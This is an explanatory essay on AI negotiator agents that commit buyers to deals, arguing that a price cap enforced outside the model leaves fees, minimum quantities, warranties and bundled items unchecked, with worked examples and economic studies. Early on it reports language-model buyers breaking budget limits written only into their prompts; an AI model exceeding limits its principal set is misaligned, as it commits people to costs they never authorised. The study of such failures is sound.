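# Checking the non-price terms of deals made by AI negotiators

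## What a price cap checks and what a deal contains

An AI negotiator is a language-model agent that proposes, counters or accepts the terms of a deal on behalf of a person or company, called the principal. The other side of the negotiation, human or software, is the counterpart. For example, a buyer's AI negotiator might write to a dozen suppliers about an order of office chairs, negotiate their offers, and commit its principal to one of them.

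Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already run AI negotiators at scale and sign binding contracts through them, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). According to MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, a human expert at Maersk approves the final agreement, while Walmart lets its system settle replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval.

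A principal who hands over that much authority will want to limit it. The simplest limit is a price cap, which is a maximum headline price enforced by software outside the language model. The headline price is the quoted price of the main item, usually per unit, before any additional charges. A non-price term is any other part of the deal that changes its cost or value. Delivery dates and warranties are non-price terms, and a price cap doesn't check either of them.

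### Why the limit sits outside the model

A model may break a limit that is only written into its instructions, although putting it there would be less work. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this with nine models in *The Automated but Risky Game*. Each buyer agent got a product, its retail price, a budget and an instruction to reject any deal above the budget, and then haggled with a seller agent for up to 30 rounds. GPT-4o-mini went over budget in 0.36% of cases, OpenAI's o3, the strongest bargainer of the nine, in 2.73%, and Qwen2.5-7B in 11.76%. All the breaches happened when the budget was below the retail price, which is when a limit matters.

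Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones seem to do better, though they were tested in a different set-up. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents through 1,800 price negotiations each on a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. Every agent had a private walk-away price as a hard limit. Seven agents committed no critical violations, which cover breaking the limit, leaving the permitted price range and making invalid moves. The worst, Qwen3.6-Plus, committed at least one in about 37 of its negotiations (2.06%).

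So limits in the prompt now mostly hold. Still, a run of 1,800 with no failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to roughly one in 600 (by the rule of thumb for zero observed events), and a company that closes thousands of contracts would notice failures at that rate. By contrast, ordinary code that compares the price with a $100 cap rejects $101 every time, whatever the counterpart wrote in the conversation, provided the code receives the right number.

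### What the software checks

Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, describe a purchasing system with its cap in that position. A platform has accepted a customer's order for one item and must buy the item from an outside seller before a deadline. The process runs like this:

1. The platform drops sellers that fail its quality and delivery requirements.
2. An estimator uses records of past offers and replies to work out how likely a seller is to accept at any given price.
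3. A planner chooses *m*, the number of AI negotiators to launch in parallel, and *b*, one price cap for all of them. It can also cancel the order.
4. The negotiators talk to the sellers. An execution layer, meaning software between the language model and the outside world, checks every action that a negotiator proposes before the action goes out.
5. The system logs offers, acceptances, rejected actions and cancellations for later audit.

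The paper writes out two conditions for the check in step 4:

*pᵢ* ≤ *b*  and  *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *xₘ* ≤ 1

Here *pᵢ* is the price in the negotiation with seller *i*, and *xᵢ* is 1 if that seller gets the order and 0 otherwise. The price must not exceed the cap, and at most one negotiation may end in a binding purchase. The check therefore uses only a price and a yes-or-no commitment. Delivery and quality matter only in step 1, as properties of a seller before negotiation, and neither condition checks them in the negotiated terms.

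The same gap runs through the planner's arithmetic. It maximises expected profit:

(*V* − *b*) × *S* − *L* × (1 − *S*) − *κm* − *δD*

*V* is what a fulfilled order is worth to the platform after all costs except the purchase itself. *S* is the chance that at least one seller accepts, and *L* is the loss if none does. Each negotiator costs *κ* to run. Each acceptance beyond the first costs *δ* to unwind, and *D* is the expected number of these extra acceptances. The terms a seller agrees to affect this formula only through *b*, so *V* is the same whether the item comes with a two-year warranty or none.

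That is a reasonable way to model a one-item purchase from screened sellers, and Xu and Zhu state its limits. They leave out bundles and the engineering of the execution layer. They also note that real procurement may settle price, delivery and warranty together, which would need a richer model of what sellers accept. Their results come from calculation and simulated markets in which no language model negotiates, so the results support the planner's choice of cap but are little evidence of how well the check would work in practice. Xu and Zhu advise anyone who deploys such a system to enforce price caps outside the language model.

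The assumption I would worry about as a buyer concerns the sellers.

In the model, a seller accepts if the cap is at or above its lowest acceptable price and otherwise declines. The main worked market has 20 sellers whose lowest acceptable prices average 1, and the planner launches 13 negotiators with a cap of 0.648, which any single seller has about a 16% chance of accepting. A real seller who finds 0.648 too low could also agree to it and recover the difference elsewhere in the contract.

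### A deal as a list of terms

For a typical purchase, "elsewhere" covers at least seven places. A deal contains:

- **price**: what the buyer pays for each unit of the main item;
- **quantity**: how many units the buyer must take, including any minimum;
- **fees**: handling, set-up and other charges on top of the price;
- **payment dates**: when the buyer's money is due;
- **renewal**: whether any part of the contract continues by itself;
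- **delivery**: when the goods arrive;
- **warranty**: how long the seller must repair or replace what breaks;
- **bundled items**: other goods or services that the buyer must take along with the main one.

A price cap is a condition on the first entry. Two deals with the same headline price get the same verdict from it, however much the other seven entries differ. (In Xu and Zhu's setting the quantity is always one, so the unit price and the price of the whole order coincide. For larger orders they don't.)

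Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, give the list a mathematical form in a benchmark called AgenticPay. A contract there is a price *p* plus a set of other terms *T*, some on a continuous scale, such as the length of a lease, and some with a fixed menu of options, such as a return policy. In slightly condensed notation, the buyer's and seller's gains are:

*U*(buyer) = *V* − *p* + *v*(*T*)

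*U*(seller) = *p* − *C* + *w*(*T*)

*V* is now the most the buyer would pay for the bare item, and *C* is the seller's base cost. The functions *v* and *w* give the money value of the other terms to each side. Adding the two gains cancels the price *p*, so the price only divides the surplus between the parties, while the other terms can make the surplus larger or smaller. Suppose that delivery a week earlier is worth $5 a unit to the buyer and costs the seller $2 a unit. Agreeing to it adds $3 a unit to the surplus, and the price determines how the parties split that gain.

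The buyer's formula also shows how little a cap guarantees. If *p* is at most *b*, the buyer's gain is at least *V* − *b* plus the lowest possible value of *v*(*T*). In AgenticPay, that lowest value is finite because every term has a permitted range or menu that both sides know. An open-ended email exchange has no such ranges or menus, so the cap alone sets no minimum on the buyer's gain.

### Tests on price alone and tests on whole contracts

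TERMS-Bench is a price-only benchmark. The buyer's gain is the walk-away price minus the agreed price, and a message can influence the bargaining but can't add a fee or shorten a warranty. Zhang and colleagues keep the design simple so that they can specify the simulated counterpart completely and trace a bad result to the agent that produced it. They also run a more commercial version, in which a merchant buying *n* units earns *n*(*v* − *p* − *c*) − *h*, where *v* is the resale value of a unit, *c* is the cost of fulfilling it and *h* is a fixed overhead. The scenario sets the quantity and costs, so the agents still bargain only over *p*. Zhang and colleagues name richer multi-issue negotiation as a next step.

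AgenticPay has agents bargain over the whole contract. Its 160 tasks cover online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental, and range from one buyer and one seller to markets with several of each. In every round, each side sends a message and a structured proposal that lists the price and the other terms. They reach a deal when both sides propose identical contracts. The main score is out of 100 and is higher for deals that create a large surplus and split it evenly. Up to 20 of those points depend only on reaching a valid deal quickly.

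Of the five models tested on AgenticPay, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest, at 42.3. At most 8.2% of any model's negotiations ran out of time, but the contracts were poor, leaving an average of 33% to 43% of the available surplus unclaimed, depending on the model. GPT-5.4 committed no critical violation in 1,800 price negotiations on TERMS-Bench and scored 35.6 on AgenticPay. The two benchmarks measure different things, so their results aren't directly comparable, but keeping to a price limit clearly doesn't prove that a model can negotiate the other terms well.

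One AgenticPay result is more reassuring. Liu and colleagues scripted a buyer that offered the full asking price but slipped an extreme clause into the accompanying text, such as a right to refunds for 100 years. Seller agents built on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct consistently spotted and refused these clauses. The test was small, and a hundred-year refund is easier to notice than a modest handling fee. Liu and colleagues also caution that their four kinds of business may not represent purchasing between companies, and newer models may well score higher than these five.

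### Software that already negotiates the other terms

Automated bargaining over non-price terms has its longest record in purchasing between companies. Walmart conducts some of its supplier negotiations through a chatbot from the company Pactum. According to Fortune (2021), Pactum's human negotiation experts set it up by asking the client what terms it wants for price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, and which trade-offs among them it would accept. This covers much more than a price cap, because the client also states its position on several non-price terms before the bargaining begins.

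Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, relaying a Bloomberg report in April 2023, reported that Walmart used a chatbot to negotiate smaller contracts for equipment it uses itself, closing deals in days instead of weeks. Pactum, the chatbot's vendor, claimed that it had negotiated with 2,000 suppliers simultaneously and saved Walmart 3% on average. The 3% isn't split between lower prices and better terms, so it doesn't show what the non-price terms were worth.

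Walmart still uses Pactum at scale to negotiate payment terms and price discounts, according to Procurement Magazine (2026). Pactum's sales page *Capture savings* describes how the agent seeks longer payment terms from a supplier and offers trade-offs such as early-payment discounts or volume commitments. With a volume commitment, the buyer pays later and promises to buy more, and the headline price need not change. If the price stays the same, a deal that met a price cap before the trade will still meet it afterwards. The trade may be excellent for the buyer, but that depends on the payment date and the quantity, which the cap doesn't cover.

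### The example order

All the worked figures from here on use one invented example of a purchase. A buyer needs 200 barcode scanners and gives its AI negotiator a price cap of $100 per scanner. The negotiator receives two offers.

| Term | Offer A | Offer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headline price | $104 per scanner | $96 per scanner |
| Quantity | 200 | 250 minimum |
| Fees | none | $6 handling per unit |
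| Payment date | 30 days after delivery | at signature |
| Renewal | none | support plan renews itself |
| Delivery | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Warranty | 2 years | 90 days |
| Bundled items | none | compulsory support plan, $900 a year |
| Result of the $100 cap | rejected | accepted |

The buyer's $100 cap correctly rules out Offer A, at $104 per unit, and allows Offer B, at $96. But Offer B is worse on every other row of the table for a buyer who needs 200 scanners. Whether those rows outweigh the $8 difference in unit price depends on each offer's total cost, and calculating that requires a money value for every row.

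## How value moves from the price into other terms

The seller behind Offer B can quote $96 per scanner and earn the rest of its return from the handling fee, the minimum quantity and the support plan. This is a value shift, a change in an unchecked term that benefits the counterpart at the principal's expense while the headline price stays within the cap. Economists studied value shifts in rent control, printer ink, online auctions and credit cards long before AI negotiators existed.

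### Value shifts and efficient trades

Some changes to non-price terms leave both sides better off. Suppose a third supplier quotes $100 per scanner for the 200 scanners and then asks to deliver later. The delay would cost the buyer $600 and save the supplier $2,000, for a combined gain of $1,400. Both sides come out ahead if the supplier compensates the buyer with a price cut of between $3 and $10 per scanner, or between $600 and $2,000 in total. A cut of $6.50 per scanner, or $1,300 in total, splits the gain evenly and leaves each side $700 better off.

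If the supplier moves the date and leaves the price at $100, the buyer bears the $600 cost and the supplier keeps the whole $2,000 saving. That is a value shift, even though the delivery date is the same as in the good trade. The table also includes a delay that saves the supplier only $200, and no payment could make that delay a good trade for both.

| Delay saves the supplier | Price per scanner | Buyer's gain | Supplier's gain | Joint gain |
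| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2,000 | $93.50 | $700 | $700 | $1,400 |
| $2,000 | $100 | −$600 | $2,000 | $1,400 |
| $200 | $100 | −$600 | $200 | −$400 |

A $100 cap accepts all three deals.

The buyer could block the two bad deals by forbidding its AI negotiator to change any non-price term, but it would also lose the $700 from the good one. Under the same rule, Walmart would have to give up much of what its Pactum chatbot does, since a longer payment term in return for a volume commitment is a trade between two non-price terms.

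The buyer gains if the compensation it receives is larger than what the change costs it, so it needs only those two figures to tell the deals apart. The delay's value to the supplier affects how hard the buyer should bargain, but the buyer doesn't need to know this value to avoid a loss.

### Lowering the price and raising a fee

The mechanism is easiest to see when the unchecked term is itself an amount of money. Let *p* be the headline price and *f* a compulsory fee per unit, so that the buyer pays *p* + *f*. The cap requires *p* ≤ *b* and puts no condition on *f*. For any amount *d*,

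(*p* − *d*) + (*f* + *d*) = *p* + *f*

The seller can therefore cut the price by *d*, add *d* to the fee and receive the same total. Offer A, at $104, is over the cap. Its seller could instead quote $99 plus a $5 fee, which would put the price under the cap while the buyer still paid $104. In drip pricing, a seller does the same thing in stages, showing part of the price first and revealing the rest later in the purchase.

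Relabelling alone gets the buyer into a deal that the cap was meant to prevent, though it doesn't make the offer more expensive. The larger danger is that the fee can then keep rising, because the cap guarantees only that the buyer pays at most *b* + *f*, and *f* has no maximum. A buyer who also caps the fee at *F* will pay at most *b* + *F*.

How much the seller can gain depends on how much weight the AI negotiator puts on the fee. Suppose it compares offers by *p* + *θf*, where *p* is the price, *f* is the fee, and *θ* is between 0 and 1. At *θ* = 1 the negotiator counts every dollar of the fee, and at *θ* = 0 it ignores the fee. If the seller raises the fee by $10 and lowers the price by *θ* × $10, the offer looks as good to the negotiator as before, but the buyer pays (1 − *θ*) × $10 more. At *θ* = 0.8 the price falls by $8 and the buyer loses $2. At *θ* = 0 the seller doesn't have to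 lower the price, and the buyer loses the full $10.

Terms such as delivery and warranty are harder to convert into a price. A shorter warranty may save the seller less in repairs than it costs the buyer in replacements. If so, it reduces the total value of the deal as well as moving value from the buyer to the seller, as does the delay in the last row of the table.

### Price ceilings and unmeasured quality

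A legal price ceiling creates a similar problem for a whole market. Buyers can't compete for a scarce good by offering more than the ceiling, but they can still compete in other ways. Steven Cheung (1974), in *A Theory of Price Control*, asked what happens to the difference between the ceiling and what buyers would have paid. The law takes that amount from the seller without assigning it to anyone else, so both sides have reason to rearrange the contract to capture it. Under rent control, for example, a landlord can charge a new tenant a large sum for the key or spend less on repairs.

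Cheung also argued that parties will favour arrangements that waste less of the disputed amount. Under a price cap, this suggests that a seller would add a fee before slowing delivery, since a fee moves money to the seller without wasting any.

The analogy is imperfect because a buyer's cap binds only that buyer, so a seller who wants $104 can sell to another customer. The seller has reason to shift value into other terms only if it wants this particular order and can recover enough of the difference through those terms.

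Cheung's theory explains why a counterpart would look for an unchecked term. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) helps explain why the principal's own agent might let the counterpart use it. In the paper's model, an agent divides effort among several tasks, and the principal sees only noisy measurements of the results. The paper concentrates on the case where how burdensome the agent finds the work depends only on total effort or attention, so tying pay more closely to one task draws attention away from the others. If a factory can count its output but can't measure quality, paying workers by the piece may give it more output of lower quality.

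Holmstrom and Milgrom derive from this that an employer should reward a measurable task less strongly when the tasks competing with it are hard to measure. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage that ignores measured performance, even if one task can be measured well. They also cite a result by Farrell and Shapiro, relevant to price caps, that a price clause can be worse than no contract because it weakens the incentive to supply quality.

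An AI negotiator told to get the lowest unit price has a target much like a piece rate. The comparison is limited, because the model concerns people who dislike effort and risk, and language models don't earn wages. But a negotiator whose developers trained or scored it on price alone may well concede on warranties to lower the price by another dollar. In the model, the principal can counter this by weakening the reward for the measurable result, for instance by not ranking offers on headline price, or by restricting the competing activity, for instance by setting a permitted range for each of the other terms.

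### Why a price cap doesn't bound the loss

The case against relying on a price cap has four premises:

1. Changing some unchecked term benefits the counterpart.
2. The same change costs the principal money.
3. The AI negotiator gives the term less weight than it deserves.
4. The counterpart can discover this.

If all four hold, the counterpart has the motive and the means to take value through that term, and the cap does not limit how much it can take.

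Of the four premises, only the cost to the principal is needed to show that the loss has no limit, provided the term has no maximum of its own. A buyer's negotiator could agree to a ruinous minimum quantity through a misunderstanding, without anyone exploiting it. The other three premises explain why a large loss is likely, so if one of them is wrong, a large loss is less likely, but there is still no limit on its size.

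A fee benefits the seller by definition, but whether other terms do depends on the seller's circumstances. A supplier with 200 scanners on its shelves gains nothing by delivering them late and may have to pay for storage. Sellers have no reason to shift value into a term that doesn't benefit them, although the buyer can still lose value there through an accident or a mistake.

**The cost to the principal** also varies. A buyer whose new warehouse opens in six weeks loses nothing if the scanners arrive in week six, so you need the buyer's own figures to tell whether a late date is expensive. Some terms also limit how much the buyer can lose. Fees and minimum quantities have no such limit, but a missing warranty can hardly cost more than replacing every scanner, plus the disruption while the replacements arrive.

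**The weight that the negotiator gives the term.** The premise that the negotiator underweights the term is the most open to dispute. People clearly underweight such terms. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, report that over a printer's life the ink cartridges cost ten times as much as the printer, and that only 3% of owners claim to have known the printing cost when they bought their printer. But a language model can read every clause in seconds, and in the AgenticPay test the seller agents consistently refused a hundred-year right to refunds. If an AI negotiator weighs every term correctly, *θ* = 1 and the seller gains nothing by moving money from the price to the fee.

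That would be a good reason to worry less, but it isn't a defence of the cap. The protection then comes from the model's judgement, and the point of a cap outside the model was to avoid depending on that judgement. (Replacing the cap with a total-cost formula doesn't remove the problem automatically either, since a formula with the wrong weight on a term would leave the same opening.)

A seller can only exploit a weakness it knows about. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, senders could withhold information from receivers, who weren't sceptical enough about what was left out. The senders predicted the receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and they earned more by withholding unfavourable information. So people can anticipate this kind of inattention well enough to profit from it.

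A supplier that deals with the same AI negotiator on many orders can experiment. It could raise the handling fee by $1 with each new order until the negotiator objects, without learning that a price cap exists. A supplier with only one order to win has to guess, so a large shift is riskier because the buyer may walk away.

### Competition between sellers

Competition might stop sellers from loading their contracts with fees, since a rival could advertise a lower total and take the customer. Shapiro made this argument in 1995 about manufacturers who sell equipment cheaply and then overcharge for parts and supplies. Gabaix and Laibson answer it with an example about hotels.

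In an example from Gabaix and Laibson, a room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests don't think about extras such as parking and telephone calls when they book, but each ends up spending $20 on them. The extras cost Hilton nothing, so in a competitive market it advertises the room at $80. A rival called Transparent charges $100 for the room, gives the extras away and tells everybody about Hilton's charges. An informed guest can avoid those charges by bringing a phone and taking a taxi, at an inconvenience worth $10. A stay at Hilton then costs that guest $90, against $100 at Transparent, so the guest chooses Hilton. Transparent has paid to educate a customer who still goes to its rival, which Gabaix and Laibson call the curse of debiasing.

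The general result depends on three quantities. Let *α* be the share of customers who ignore the extras when choosing a seller, *e* the cost of avoiding the extras, and *P* the most that a seller can charge for them. Sellers can keep the extras hidden and expensive if

*α* > *e* / *P*

At the high price *P*, only the inattentive share *α* of customers buys the extras, so a seller earns *αP* per customer on the extras. At the lower price *e*, everybody buys them, and the seller earns *e* per customer. Hiding the price is more profitable when *αP* is larger than *e*. In the hotel example, *e*/*P* is 10/20, so hidden charges persist if more than half of the guests are inattentive.

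With three-quarters of guests inattentive and perfect competition, the formulas give a room price of $85. Inattentive guests pay $105 in total, while informed guests pay $85 and put up with $10 of inconvenience. The hotel receives an average of $100 per guest, which equals its cost. Competition returns the revenue from extras to customers through a lower room price, but that lower price also goes to informed guests, who didn't pay for any extras.

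Learning makes hidden charges harder to sustain. Gabaix and Laibson extend the model to guests who face the extras repeatedly. If every guest faces them *T* times and an inattentive one pays *n* times before learning, the condition becomes *α* > (*e*/*P*) × (*T*/*n*). For four stays and a guest who learns after one, the right-hand side is 2, and the condition can't hold because *α* is a share and can't exceed 1. An AI negotiator that starts every purchase with no record of earlier invoices is like a guest who never learns, with *n* equal to *T*. A company can change that by giving it those invoices. Gabaix and Laibson expect learning to make the charges on a particular extra fade over time, but they also expect sellers to keep inventing new charges.

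The hotel's extras are avoidable, while the handling fee and the support plan in Offer B are compulsory. If Hilton's $20 were compulsory too, an informed guest would pay $100 at either hotel and have no reason to prefer Hilton. Transparent would still lose the guests who compare only room prices, and Gabaix and Laibson find that hidden charges persist here too. But in a perfectly competitive market everybody would end up paying $100. A compulsory fee does lasting damage when competition is too weak to push the headline price down by the same amount, as it may be when only two or three suppliers can deliver the goods.

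A price cap makes it harder for competition to help the buyer. Suppose a guest's booking software caps the room price at $90. It rejects Transparent at $100 and accepts Hilton at $80 before anyone compares the totals. Offer A loses to Offer B in the same way. Sellers facing such a buyer must compete on the headline price first, and a seller with an all-inclusive price may never reach the comparison of totals.

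### Shipping charges in online auctions

Researchers can use online auctions to measure how people weigh a charge outside the headline price, because the seller can change the shipping charge without changing the item. In *A Test of the Revenue Equivalence Theorem using Field Experiments on eBay*, Hossain and Morgan ran 80 auctions, 40 for music CDs and 40 for Xbox games. They varied the opening bid and the shipping charge but kept their sum, *p* + *f*, fixed. One combination was an opening bid of one cent with $3.99 for shipping, according to the Haas School of Business's *Maximizing Sales on eBay*. Bidders responded more to the item's price than to the shipping charge, although standard auction theory predicts the same revenue however the seller divides the sum.

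Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010), in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, also studied disclosure. They used field and natural experiments in online auctions to measure how the seller's revenue changed with the size of the shipping charge and how openly the seller showed it. When the charge was hidden, raising it increased revenue, so bids fell by less than the charge rose (the bidders' *θ* was below 1, in the notation above). When the charge was low, the seller did better by disclosing it. Changes in the number of bidders didn't explain either result.

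Hiding a charge can backfire. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why we do what we do on eBay* describes auctions in which Hossain and Morgan sold iPods on Yahoo's Taiwanese site with different starting prices, shipping fees and ways of hiding the fees. Average revenue was 3% lower in the auctions that hid the fee. *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression: Evidence from Field Experiments*, a forerunner of the 2010 paper, found that how a seller split the price no longer affected revenue once bidders could see each part. The effect also disappeared on eBay when the site began displaying shipping fees prominently.

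The bidders were people buying inexpensive consumer goods, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI negotiators. Disclosure helped them because they then took the fee into account, but a price cap checks only the headline price. It accepts $99 plus a $5 fee even when the seller prints the fee in bold on the first page.

### Credit card fees after a legal limit

When a limit reduces a seller's revenue from one term, the seller can sometimes, though not always, recover it on another. In the hotel model, if all guests are inattentive and a regulator limits the extras to $12, the competitive room price rises from $80 to $88 and guests still pay $100 in total.

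Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, tested the claim on American credit cards. The CARD Act, a 2009 federal law, restricted charges such as late fees and over-limit fees on consumer cards but didn't target small-business cards. The researchers followed 160 million card accounts and compared how the costs of the two kinds of card changed. Anything that affected both kinds, such as the financial crisis, should largely cancel out in this comparison.

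The fee limits reduced consumers' annual borrowing costs by 1.6% of their average daily balances, and by more than 5.3% for people with low credit scores. If issuers had recovered the money elsewhere, interest charges should have risen on consumer cards relative to business cards, or lending should have shrunk. The study found no evidence of either and estimated that the law saved consumers $11.9 billion a year. The result may differ from the hotel model because few consumers were aware of the fees and issuers faced limited competition. Under those conditions, issuers would not have fully passed the fee revenue on through lower interest rates, so losing it would not have forced those rates up.

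So value doesn't always reappear in another term, and a limit on fees can save real money. The study is weaker evidence that a buyer would save by limiting only the headline price. The CARD Act restricted charges that customers tended to overlook. It also limited some increases in the more visible interest rate, but it set no maximum on the rate. A price cap limits only the visible term, so a seller can recover the money through terms the buyer is less likely to notice.

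### Sellers facing AI assistants

Sellers may change what they do when buyers use AI assistants, because an assistant can avoid charges that the buyer would have paid. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) studied this in a simulated rental car market where language models played the renters, the assistants and six sellers.

The sellers listed a daily rate of about $70, below their cost of $80, and made up the gap with two charges. One was a refuelling charge of up to $15, which the renter could avoid only by driving to a pump. The other was an add-on of up to $12 that applied unless the renter or an assistant cancelled it online before a deadline. Each seller could change its rate, both charges, where the charges appeared in the contract, and how hard the add-on was to cancel.

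Each market ran for eight periods without assistants. Huang and Xiao then copied it into several versions and ran each for another 24 periods with the same renters and random events. The versions differed in whether half of the 200 renters received an assistant and whether the sellers could adapt or had to keep their earlier terms. Comparing the versions separates the effect of the assistants from the effect of the sellers' response.

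Across 30 markets, assistants that could cancel the add-on saved their users $13.70 per rental day when sellers couldn't respond, and $8.70 when they could. About $3.70 of that $8.70 came from securing a car, and the rest came from lower rental bills. Renters without an assistant sometimes failed to book a car, more often when the posted fees were high, and those who failed paid $120 for taxis.

The adapting sellers raised their daily rates by an average of $4.40 (give or take $1.80) and cut their fees. For every dollar of fee revenue they had lost to the assistants, they gained $1.20 from the higher rates and gave up $0.65 through the lower fees, recovering about $0.55 (interval $0.24 to $0.86). In the 20 markets that Huang and Xiao added as a replication, sellers recovered $0.33, with an interval that included zero. Renters who never had an assistant paid $0.38 more per day, which was too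 little to distinguish from no change.

Here the value moved from the fees into the headline price, while a price cap encourages the opposite. The sellers lost revenue on a charge that the assistants could cancel, and they were free to raise the daily rate instead because nobody in the simulation had a price cap. A cap at the old rate would have blocked the increase, but the experiment doesn't test which other term the sellers would then have changed.

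These figures are specific to this simulated market. Huang and Xiao's simulated renters opened the fine print on 82.5% of days, whereas in a field study they cite, at most 1% of shoppers opened a software licence. Prices were still changing when the simulation ended. The sellers' behaviour also depended heavily on which model played them. When Huang and Xiao replaced only the seller model, the new sellers charged no fees 87% of the time and left their daily rates almost unchanged.

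Sellers could also defeat the assistants without changing any price by accepting cancellations only by phone. Renters whose assistants could cancel for them got out of the add-on in time on 97% of rentals when the seller accepted an online form, but on at most 13% under a phone-only rule. The sellers rarely made cancelling harder in the main experiment, but a real contract can contain such a rule, and a cap on the daily rate would not prevent it.

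## Quantity and bundled items

A lower unit price may not save the buyer money if the contract requires the buyer to take more units than it needs. Offer B charges $96 per scanner with a minimum of 250, so the goods cost 250 × $96 = $24,000. Offer A's 200 scanners at $104 cost $20,800. The buyer expects to resell the 50 scanners it doesn't need from Offer B for $40 each. The $2,000 from resale would reduce the cost of Offer B's goods to $22,000, which is still $1,200 more than Offer A's.

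### Minimum orders

Let *n* be the number of units the buyer needs, *q* the number it must take, *p* the unit price and *s* the resale price of a surplus unit. The cost per needed unit is

(*pq* − *s*(*q* − *n*)) / *n* = *p* + (*p* − *s*)(*q* − *n*) / *n*

For Offer B, the cost per needed scanner is $96 + $56 × 50/200 = $110. The buyer loses $56 on each of the 50 surplus scanners, which adds $14 to the cost of each of the 200 it needs. If the seller raised the minimum to 400, the cost per needed scanner would be $152, but Offer B would still satisfy the $100 cap.

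The resale price is the least certain of these numbers. If nobody buys the surplus scanners, the cost per needed unit is $120. But a buyer that expects to replace 20 broken scanners next year can count those 20 as needed and resell only 30.

A minimum order can also be worth accepting. If Offer B's price were $85 per scanner, the 250 scanners would cost $21,250, or $19,250 after resale, which is $1,550 less than Offer A's goods. The goods in the two offers would cost the same if Offer B's price were $91.20. The $85 deal would fail a rule that forbade any surplus but pass one that compared cost per needed unit.

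### Pack sizes and units of measure

Pack sizes raise the quantity in a less obvious way. If a supplier sells scanners only in cartons of 24, a buyer who needs 200 must take nine cartons, or 216 scanners. With a minimum order *m* and a pack size *k*, the smallest possible order is

*q* = *k* × ⌈max(*n*, *m*) / *k*⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A minimum of 250 and cartons of 24 together force the buyer to take 264 scanners, for $25,344 at $96 each.

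The unit in the price may also differ from the unit the buyer has in mind. Broadcom's VMware sells software for running many virtual computers on one machine and charges for some of it by processor core. According to Licenseware's *VMware’s Official Floor Is 16 Cores Per CPU, Not 72*, Broadcom's documents set a minimum of 16 cores per physical processor. A customer with an eight-core processor therefore pays for 16 cores, which doubles the price per actual core. Switching cores off in the machine's settings doesn't reduce the count.

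A minimum on the whole order can have a larger effect, because it can multiply a small customer's bill without changing the unit price. CRN's *Broadcom VMware Ups Minimum Core Purchase ‘Substantially,’ Levies Late Renewal Penalties* reported a distributor's memo that raised the minimum VMware purchase from 16 cores to 72, starting on 10 April 2025. At the same price per core, a customer needing 16 cores would have paid 4.5 times as much. Broadcom seems to have dropped the plan. BornCity's *VMWare by Broadcom* described the requirement as probably withdrawn, and Licenseware, which sells licence-management software, found no 72-core minimum on Broadcom's public pages in August 2026.

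### Volume commitments

Under a volume commitment, the buyer promises to buy a minimum amount over a longer period, usually in return for a discount. For example, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority defines a committed spend agreement as one in which a customer agrees to spend a minimum amount with a cloud provider over several years and receives a percentage discount on its spending (quoted in Kaur, *CMA inquiry group publishes provisional findings of cloud services market investigation*).

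Suppose a customer commits to $100,000 a year for a 10% discount and must pay any shortfall. If its usage would cost $120,000 at list prices, it pays $108,000 and saves $12,000. If its usage would cost only $80,000, it still pays $100,000 and loses $20,000. The unit price is 10% lower in both cases, so a unit-price cap gives the negotiator no reason to refuse the commitment.

To price a commitment, the buyer needs a usage forecast that includes years when usage is low. Some drawbacks of a commitment are harder to price. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found in its *Cloud services market study final report* that committed-spend discounts can reduce customers' costs, but their structure can encourage customers to use a single provider.

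### Bargaining over quantity and total payment

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied how AI negotiators handle quantity by running 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents bargained over a quantity *q* and a total payment *T* instead of a unit price.

The buyer is a retailer that sells the product for $60, and the seller makes it for $30. Only the buyer knows whether its customers will want about 80 units or about 40, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. The seller knows that the two cases are equally likely. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both earn nothing if they fail to agree. Their profits are:

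Buyer's profit = 60 × E[min(*D*, *q*)] − *T*

Seller's profit = *T* − 30*q*

*D* is the uncertain demand, and E[ ] is the average over all possible levels of demand. The buyer has *q* units and can't sell more than customers want, so it sells the smaller of *D* and *q*. Unsold units are worth nothing. Both agents' prompts included these formulas and an instruction never to accept a loss.

The formulas show what happens when the quantity changes and the unit price doesn't. The table applies them to a buyer with low demand who pays $42 per unit.

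| Quantity | Total payment | Buyer's expected revenue | Buyer's profit | Seller's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | $1,680 | $2,161 | $481 | $480 |
| 50 | $2,100 | $2,350 | $250 | $600 |
| 60 | $2,520 | $2,395 | −$125 | $720 |

The seller earns $12 on every unit, so it wants a larger order whether or not the buyer can sell the goods. Raising the order from 40 to 60 units earns the seller another $240 and costs the buyer $606.

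In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The unit price barely differed between large and small contracts. High-demand buyers ordered an average of 74.3 units at $42.35 each, and low-demand buyers ordered 41.0 units at $41.30. Among low-demand buyers, 20.5% ordered at least 5% more than the ideal 40 units.

The agents were otherwise good at finding deals, agreeing in 98.9% of negotiations and capturing 95.4% of the largest possible joint profit. The payment only divides the joint profit, so once a deal is made, only a wrong quantity can reduce that profit. Wrong quantities in deals that were profitable for both sides caused 2.89 of the 4.56 percentage points lost. Failed negotiations caused another 1.11, and deals that lost money for one side caused the remaining 0.56.

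The negotiations took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the game-theoretic benchmark. Under the prompts, each extra round shrank both sides' profits, and after this penalty the agents kept only 66.2% of the possible joint profit. Liang and Xu treat that figure as a stress test because a round between language models lasts seconds.

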